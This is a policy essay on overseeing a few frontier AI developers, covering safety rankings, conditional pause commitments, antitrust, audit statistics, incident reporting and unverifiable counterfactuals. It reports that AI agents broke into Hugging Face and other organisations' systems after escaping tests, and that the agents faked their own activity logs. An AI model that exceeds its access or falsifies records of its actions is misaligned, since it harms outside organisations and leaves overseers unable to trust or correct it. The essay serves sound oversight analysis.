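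Changes in rank between editions are hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, probably in part because of its conduct, since reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. But this was also the first edition for which xAI did not return the questionnaire, and the institute had added a new reviewer and two headings, on safety incidents and military use.

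The institute acknowledges a larger problem with having to assume that companies' official reports are true. It can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose this. A careful but secretive company will therefore score worse than it should.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine its models. This argument has some merit, though a customer who wants to misuse a model won't add controls. Axios also noted that several of the reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI. A less concerned panel might have given every company a higher grade, but this wouldn't necessarily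 have changed the ranking.

A second comparison, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The two editions cover different sets of companies, which may explain part of the fall. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to care about it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. If so, publishing a ranking puts little pressure on the lowest-scoring companies.

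Only seven of the thirteen companies wrote their own reports for the transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the researchers had to write the other six, including Anthropic's. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose far more than the rest about how they build their models, so an average that includes them isn't a natural benchmark for the three frontier companies. A high score also doesn't show that a model is safe, since a company could earn one by candidly describing a dangerous model.

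### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers already apply relative standards to themselves. Most leading companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework used to set almost absolute standards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below an acceptable level. A footnote allowed one exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk.

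Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped this promise (Anthropic, 2026). One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

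Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term roughly covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI that has helped double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay its own until it at least matches them.

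This leaves a gap. Suppose all three leading developers are close to building such a model, and one of Anthropic's two rivals has strong safeguards while the other doesn't. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and one of its rivals isn't careful.

A small industry is an advantage here. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them were careful would be 64% if Anthropic had two rivals, but only about 2% if it had 17. Anthropic would also have fewer rivals to check, although it warns that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

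OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has a similar clause. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risk has really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective".

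The last condition should stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a careless rival's level. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one developer has released a dangerous system, a second can argue that its own adds little risk, and a third can argue the same with more justification. Each may be right about its own contribution, even though the baseline risk keeps rising.

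OpenAI may change these terms. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still links to the 2025 version of the framework and declares that the company's Astra model has reached its critical level for hacking ability.

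The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute adds that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026 only on condition that developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that all of them could verify.

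A company that drops its promise to pause may still pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written after a rather negative first reaction, stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the delay was voluntary, and the old policy would have given outsiders a firmer standard to hold Anthropic to.

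### What comparison does well

That chief executive, Dario Amodei, also makes the best case for comparing developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a good practice puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

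Amodei is describing his own strategy, so his account isn't strong evidence that it works. It is plausible, though, because the leading developers compete for the same small group of researchers. Anthropic's policy also includes a version of the idea. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't commit to delaying a model in the meantime.

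The transparency index suggests that companies could become much more transparent by copying one another. In 2024 the average company met 58 of the 100 indicators, but 96 of the indicators were met by at least one company. The average fell in the following edition, so companies apparently did little copying.

The most useful comparison for a regulator may be a single counterexample, which requires no average and so works with three firms, or even two. If one developer says that a proper pathogen test takes three months and a rival has completed an equally good one in six weeks, the regulator knows that six weeks can be enough. Comparison also exposes outliers, such as a company with no published safety framework when five others have one. The regulator can ask that company why, even if it hasn't yet decided what a good framework contains.

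If the regulator went further and made the best performer's practice compulsory for everyone, developers might learn not to be the one that raises the standard. This concern draws on the laboratory experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, in which prices were highest when the regulator used the best performer as the yardstick.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual outer safeguards switched off, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to go along with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved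 at least as well overall as Anthropic's models.

Neither company could choose the tests for its own models, which makes the results more credible than an ordinary self-assessment. They still don't produce a ranking, because a model that refuses most questions makes fewer mistakes but is less useful, and each company designed its tests with its own models in mind. The exercise also left out unreleased models, and either company could have refused to take part. Regulators can avoid some of these problems by giving every firm one common test, as bank supervisors do.

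### Why three developers can't simply compare notes

Developers who want to learn from one another have to talk, but talks between rivals raise concerns under competition law. If two bakeries in a large city agree to bake less bread, customers can go to a third, but they have no better alternative if the three leading AI developers agree to improve their models more slowly.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement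 that would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" in place of individual accountability. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so on their view Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful, but an agreement by all three companies to delay for six weeks isn't. That is awkward for safety, since the companies say they are reluctant to slow down because their rivals might not. The evidence in the lawsuit is largely public statements, so companies may also become more careful about announcing what they would do if their rivals did the same.

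The companies disagree about whether they need legal protection. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work could begin without one, and by 15 September OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

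Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks.

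An antitrust exemption may be unnecessary for much joint safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers aren't a representative poll of the profession. Their position still makes sense, because the legal risk depends heavily on what the companies discuss. Warning a rival about a flaw in a safety test doesn't deprive customers of anything, whereas agreeing on a release date might.

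A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting information from each developer separately, so that they wouldn't need to talk to one another. It would still have to be careful about what it published. An average or total conceals individual figures in a large industry, but if there are only three developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other two's combined spending. If only two take part, each learns the other's exact figure.

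## Statistical auditing when there are few firms to sample

A tax authority can examine only a small share of the returns it receives, so it uses statistics to choose which ones to check and to infer from those how honest the rest are. Food, customs and workplace inspectors work much the same way.

### How a tax authority uses a sample

Random audits show how common cheating is. If inspectors examine 10,000 random tax returns and find that 1,500 understate the tax owed, the violation rate is 15%, give or take 0.7 percentage points. That margin depends on the number of returns audited and hardly at all on the number filed, so 10,000 audits work about as well for 100 million returns as for one million.

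The authority can then compare the dishonest returns with the honest ones. It might find that people who run cash businesses and claim unusually large expenses cheat three times as often as average. A statistical model turns such patterns into a risk score for every return, and inspectors spend most of their time on the returns with the highest scores. They still need some random audits, because a model trained only on data from people inspectors already suspected will keep flagging the same kinds of people.

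Most taxpayers never meet an inspector, but the possibility of an inspection affects how they behave. In the simplest economic model, someone who cares only about money cheats if the gain is larger than the chance of detection times the penalty. If hiding $1,000 of tax carries a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Few penalties are that harsh, yet most people pay. Some are honest, and others know that their employers and banks report their income to the tax authority.

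### Auditing every firm

A regulator overseeing four AI developers can audit all of them every year, so none avoids scrutiny by chance. The difficulty lies in interpreting the findings.

If two of the four developers have broken a rule, the violation rate among them is exactly 50%, with no sampling error. But this is weak evidence of how likely AI developers in general are to break it. Treated as a sample, two out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93%, so the regulator has little idea what to expect from a fifth company, or from the same four in a few years.

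A regulator needs to know the base rate, the share of firms that break a rule, to judge how often its alarms are correct. Suppose a test catches 90% of violations but also raises false alarms for 10% of compliant firms. If half of all firms break the rule, an alarm is correct 90% of the time. If only one firm in a hundred does, an alarm is correct about 8% of the time. A tax authority can estimate the base rate, but a regulator of four developers has too small a sample to do so. It has to investigate each alarm on its merits, which is at least practical with so few firms.

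A regulator overseeing three or four developers would have too few past violations to build a statistical risk score. One rule of thumb is to have at least ten violations for each factor in the score, so even a simple score with five factors needs 50. If the regulator caught each of four developers once a year, collecting 50 violations would take more than twelve years, and the early cases would involve AI models long out of use.

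Audits could still deter violations, since every developer would know one was coming. But an auditor can visit a company every year and still miss a violation, and California doesn't yet require such visits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53, its frontier AI law, and has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

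The penalty is also small. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. If concealing a violation is worth more than $1 million, the fine alone won't deter it, even when detection is certain. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, especially in an industry where every company is well known.

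### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that four developers go five years without a disaster. That is 20 firm-years, and it sounds reassuring.

If each firm has the same chance p of a disaster every year, the chance of a clean record over N firm-years is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

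The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Four firms observed for five years give 20 firm-years, so if there are no disasters, the bound is about 15% a year per firm (14% without the approximation). At 15%, the four firms together would have a disaster about every 20 months, and five years without one can't rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

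| Number of firms | Upper bound on each firm's yearly rate after five clean years | Clean years needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 100 |
| 4 | 15% | 75 |
| 18 | 3.3% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.3 |

Even a bound of 1% per firm per year wouldn't be very comforting, because at that rate four firms would have a one in three chance of at least one disaster among them within ten years.

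The calculation also makes the firms look too safe. It assumes that the risk stays constant, although developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. It also assumes that the firms' failures are independent, but if all four use similar training methods and testing software, a flaw in one is likely to exist in the others. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, five clean years count as only five observations, and the bound rises to roughly 50%.

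Lesser incidents happen more often, which is one reason safety investigators in other industries study near misses. But collecting enough of them still takes a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new rule has halved the rate of some incident, a regulator needs a period before the rule with roughly 46 incidents and an equally long period after it, with an expected 23. If each of four firms has one such incident a year before the rule, each period must last more than eleven years.

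### Sampling inside the firms

The regulator could instead sample activity inside each company, such as sessions (single conversations or tasks that a model works through), training runs or release decisions. Four developers produce far more sessions than any auditor could read. But the regulator would learn much less about the industry from a thousand sessions at one company than from one session at each of a thousand companies, because sessions at the same company share a model, managers and safeguards.

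Statisticians measure this likeness by the intra-firm correlation, ρ, which is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between firms. If a model breaks some safety rule in 3% of sessions at one developer, 7% at another, 12% at a third and 18% at the fourth, the average is 10% and ρ is about 0.05. This means that about 95% of the variation is between sessions at the same firm.

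With k firms and m sessions from each, the effective sample size is

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With 1,000 sessions at each of four firms and ρ = 0.05, the denominator is 50.95, so the 4,000 sessions provide about as much information about the industry as 79 independent ones.

| Firms | Sessions at each | Total sessions | Independent sessions they are worth (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 28 |
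| 4 | 100 | 400 | 67 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 79 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2,051 |

Reading more sessions from the same few firms soon adds little information. If the correlation between sessions from the same firm is 0.05, any number of sessions from four firms gives the regulator at most as much information as 4/0.05, or 80, independent sessions. If the regulator instead read 4,000 sessions spread evenly over 200 firms, they would give as much information as about 2,000 independent sessions.

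If the overall violation rate is 10%, a regulator could estimate it to within about 1 percentage point from 4,000 independent sessions. With an effective sample of 79, the margin of error is nearly 7 points. In practice it is about 11, because the regulator has only four firms from which to estimate how much firms differ. The regulator could then say only that the rate was between zero and 21%.

Having so few firms to sample is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to predict how a new developer would behave, or how the existing ones would behave after a change of management or method. It matters much less for measuring one firm's current behavior. A random sample of 1,000 sessions at a single developer measures that developer's current violation rate to within about 2 percentage points, whatever its rivals are doing. It also matters little for the current average of the four firms,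 because the regulator has sampled all of them and the differences between them therefore add no uncertainty to the average.

Random sampling also works well for finding common violations. If 1% of a developer's sessions break a rule, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If staff don't know in advance which sessions an auditor will pick, they can't tidy up only those.

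Finding rare and dangerous events requires a full search of the records. At a California hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified that the company had reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests in response to news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The company found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. A random sample of 1,000 logs would have had only a 2% chance of including any of the three.

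Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, but that figure should be used with care because the cases look more like results of one mistake than independent failures. All three arose in tests by an outside partner, which had left internet access open although the instructions told the model it had none. OpenAI's incident is a more extreme example of related cases. About 700 of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, but they were coordinating, so they count as one observation for estimating how often such attacks happen.

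An auditor also needs a complete and honest set of records to sample from, and the company controls them. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what its agents had done, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and the investigators couldn't learn what had happened then by sampling those 18 days. METR also found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Tax inspectors can check a dishonest taxpayer's return against records from a bank or an employer. Here the outside record would have to come from the victim or from monitoring that the agents couldn't alter.

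### What incident reporting has produced so far

Regulators can also collect cases from incident reports. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents, as AEI notes. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office must review only those from developers, according to the text of the law published by the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, according to CSIS.

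*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. After eleven months, there is little public evidence that it has done so. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, didn't give a number. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's incident had not met the law's threshold.

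The summer's other known incidents fell outside the law too. Mission Local lists further intrusions by AI systems from Anthropic and Meta, and a case in May, uncovered by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The reporting duty covers a limited set of events outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, or physical injury and death. Before the bill passed, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

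Snow acknowledged that the public knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Voluntary disclosures are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents occur. If one developer has ten incidents, searches hard and reports eight, while another has 30, hardly looks and reports six, the first appears more dangerous. In a large industry, a regulator could audit a random sample of firms to learn how many incidents usually go unreported, and correct for it. With only four firms, it has to examine how each one searches for incidents.

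Developers must also send the emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page specifies a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Four developers on the three-month schedule would send 16 summaries a year, few enough that one official could read them all closely. The official might learn more from them than from a count of incidents.

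Sharing safety reports between states would add few new incidents to the sample, because the same few companies would be reporting to every state. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A state could then learn of incidents that no developer had reported to it, but many of the pooled reports would be duplicates.

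California may soon expand its incident-reporting duty. Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session after another hearing in late October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 18 November the governor's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting and make independent testing compulsory. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If developers had to report all of these, the state would have enough cases to sort by cause, but still too few independent ones to estimate a rate reliably.

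### Publishing totals without identifying the firms

From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's register entry for the report, lists that day as the first deadline. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law's reporting section doesn't define "anonymized" or set a minimum number of companies for aggregation.

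Official statisticians have long had to avoid revealing individual firms' data when they publish figures on industries with few firms. A common rule is to publish a total only if at least three firms contribute to it, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

Three contributors may not be enough if one of them dominates. Suppose developer A reports nine incidents, B two and C one, for a total of twelve. B can subtract its own two and conclude that A had at most ten, which is only 11% above the true figure. To prevent this, many statistical offices apply the p% rule, under which they withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p per cent. With p set at 15, California couldn't publish the total. It could publish the same total if four developers had reported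 three incidents each, because a developer that subtracted its own three would be left with nine to divide among three rivals.

Publishing a breakdown of incidents without exposing individual firms is even harder than publishing a total. Each report gives the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A table of a dozen incidents by quarter and type would contain mostly ones and zeros. If statisticians hid a single entry, a reader could recover it by subtracting the others from the total, so they have to hide a second entry to protect the first. With four firms, they would soon have hidden most of the table. Some agencies add random noise to their figures instead, but enough noise to conceal one firm's nine incidents would make a total of twelve meaningless.

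Removing names from a written description doesn't help much either. Anyone who follows the news would recognise an account of AI agents that escaped from a test and broke into a company that hosts AI models.

If California followed official statisticians' practice, its first report might contain a single total, or no figures at all if only one or two companies had filed. Publishing so little would still protect developers that report candidly, which is a legitimate aim. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven basic design choices. But with only four developers, the state can't publish much detail and still offer much anonymity.

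The emergency office has two ways around this. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests but allows the office or the attorney general to send them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Lawmakers could therefore see the full reports even if the public summary were nearly empty. The office could also ask the four companies for permission to publish, as statistical agencies sometimes do when a figure would identify a firm. Developers would probably agree for incidents they had already made public, and be more reluctant about those unknown outside the company.

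## Counterfactuals that cannot be checked

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend three months testing whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Developer A runs the test, strengthens its safeguards and releases the model. A year later, nobody has used it to make a pathogen. To judge whether the law did any good, a regulator has to compare this outcome with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the law. With only three or four developers, the regulator can rarely make that comparison reliably.

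### Three questions about one rule

A regulator deciding whether a developer was negligent asks what a careful one would have done in its place. Comparing firms can help, because if a rival found the danger in a similar model, the developer could probably have found it too. But comparison can't reveal a failure that every developer shares.

To judge whether the law changed anything, a legislator needs to know what firm A would have done without it. The firm might have run the same test anyway, or even a longer one. Comparing A with other firms helps only if some of them are similar to A and exempt from the law, and there are no such firms if the law covers every frontier developer. Firms just below the revenue threshold are poor substitutes because they have less money and usually weaker models.

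The public cares most about what would have happened to it without the law. Comparing firms barely helps answer this, because a pandemic that firm A's model helped to start would reach firm B's customers too. An attacker who couldn't get help from A might get it from B, in which case A's extra care would have made no difference. In most years, nothing terrible would have happened with or without the law.

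### The arithmetic of four firms

Suppose four developers take the same safety test twice, a year apart, and only one, A, adopts a new safeguard in between. A's violation rate falls by 5 percentage points, and the others' rates fall by 1, 2 and 3 points. Even if the safeguard did nothing, A had a one in four chance of improving the most, assuming each developer was equally likely to.

This reasoning is called a permutation test. The regulator treats each firm in turn as the adopter and calculates the share of firms whose result looks at least as good as the real adopter's. That share is the p-value, and researchers usually want it to be 5% or less. A's p-value is 25%, and it would still be 25% if A's violation rate had fallen by 50 points.

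If two of the four firms adopt the safeguard, there are six possible pairs of adopters, so the p-value can't go below one in six. With k adopters among n firms, the lowest possible p-value is

1 / C(n, k), where C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

is the number of ways to choose k firms from n.

| Number of firms | Lowest p-value, one adopter | Lowest p-value, two adopters | Lowest p-value, half the firms adopt |
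|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 17% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

With a single adopter, reaching 5% takes 20 firms. These figures also assume that the regulator decided in advance to look only for improvements. If it would have counted a deterioration as well, the limit for two adopters out of four rises to one in three.

A regulator can get a lower p-value by assuming that the changes at different firms follow a bell curve and testing how far A's improvement lies outside the spread of the others. With only three other firms, A would have to beat their average by about 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 if there were 17 others. In the example, A would need a fall of about 5.4 points, so its 5-point fall would be slightly too small. Three observations are also far too few to show whether the bell curve assumption is reasonable.

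### Artificial twins and firms that copy

When no single firm resembles the adopter, researchers can build a comparison out of several, a method called synthetic control. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2010) used it to study a tobacco-control programme that Californians approved in 1988. They combined other states into an artificial California whose cigarette sales had closely followed the real one's before the programme, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards. To check the result, they repeated the analysis for each of the 38 other states as if that state had adopted the programme. California stood out most of the 39, giving a p-value of 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

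Suppose that before A adopts its safeguard, its violation rate is 12%, B's is 10% and C's is 16%. An artificial A made of two thirds B and one third C would also have a rate of 12%. A year later B is at 8% and C at 11%, so the artificial A is at 9%. If the real A is at 6%, the safeguard seems to have cut the violation rate by 3 percentage points. With four developers, though, the permutation test can't give a p-value below 25%. And if A started with a lower rate than all its rivals, no weighted average of them could match it.

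Copying also makes a safeguard's effect look smaller than it is. If B had adopted the same safeguard and also gained 3 points, it would be at 5% and the artificial A at 7%. The estimated effect would shrink from 3 points to 1, although the safeguard worked just as well.

Amodei argues that his company, Anthropic, can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, partly because rivals take up its methods and practices. If he is right, comparing Anthropic with those rivals would understate its benefits. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and the comparison would miss much of that harm too. Nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic, so outsiders can't check whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

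### Comparing a firm with its own past

A before-and-after comparison needs only one firm. It works well when little else changes, as when a factory replaces one machine and counts defects before and after. At an AI developer, the models, staff, computing power and tests may all change within months, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of a new oversight measure from the effects of those changes.

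METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how uncertain such comparisons are even with unusually good data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

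These figures don't show what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. Checking that estimate would require observing Anthropic over the same period without AI helping its researchers.

Researchers often estimate a measure's effect by subtracting the change at a firm that didn't adopt it, which removes the effects of events that hit both firms. But leading AI developers often respond to the same events at the same time. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after a series of incidents with misbehaving models, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety. Neither company can therefore be used to estimate what would have happened at the other without a slowdown.

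### What bank researchers could test

Bank supervision has produced much better evidence because there are so many banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the Federal Reserve's division of the United States into twelve districts. Records of supervisors' working time showed that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after accounting for their size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district might rank much lower in another, so the paper could compare top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere that got less attention.

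The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They didn't grow more slowly or earn less. There were twelve districts with five top-ranked banks each, so up to 60 closely watched banks could be matched against many others at any one time. The comparison is imperfect because being a large bank in a small district may affect a bank in other ways. All the banks also had some supervision, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with none.

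In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervisors. In 1983 the regulator of American savings and loan associations, which mainly took deposits and made home loans, moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the office's supervisors left instead of moving, and examinations became less frequent across five states. Because the move was unrelated to how risky the local institutions were, Kandrac and Schlusche could compare them with institutions in districts that kept their examiners.

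The institutions that lost supervision grew faster, bought riskier assets and relied more on low-quality capital to absorb losses. They also became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and badly hurt Texas and its neighbours, so researchers have to separate that effect from the effect of losing examiners. They can at least attempt this because there were hundreds of institutions.

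Together, the two studies are good evidence that supervision changes what banks do. They are weaker evidence about its effects on the public, although costly bank failures are themselves a harm because someone has to repay the depositors. Neither design would work for frontier AI. If New York's AI office lost all its staff, every developer it oversees would lose the same supervisor at once, so none of them could serve as a comparison group.

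### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. It based this on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One reason it gives for the latter is its experience with earlier models, which is a comparison with the firm's own past. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

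In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

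If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, there would have been none even without the safeguards. A clean record up to July 2026 would then be no evidence that the safeguards work, and a more capable model could be dangerous under the same safeguards.

Waiting to see what happens wouldn't soon settle a disagreement about risk. Suppose Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, a critic puts it at 10%, and a regulator thinks each is equally likely to be right. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99% if Anthropic is right and 90% if the critic is. After one such year, the regulator should raise its confidence in Anthropic's figure only from 50% to about 52%.

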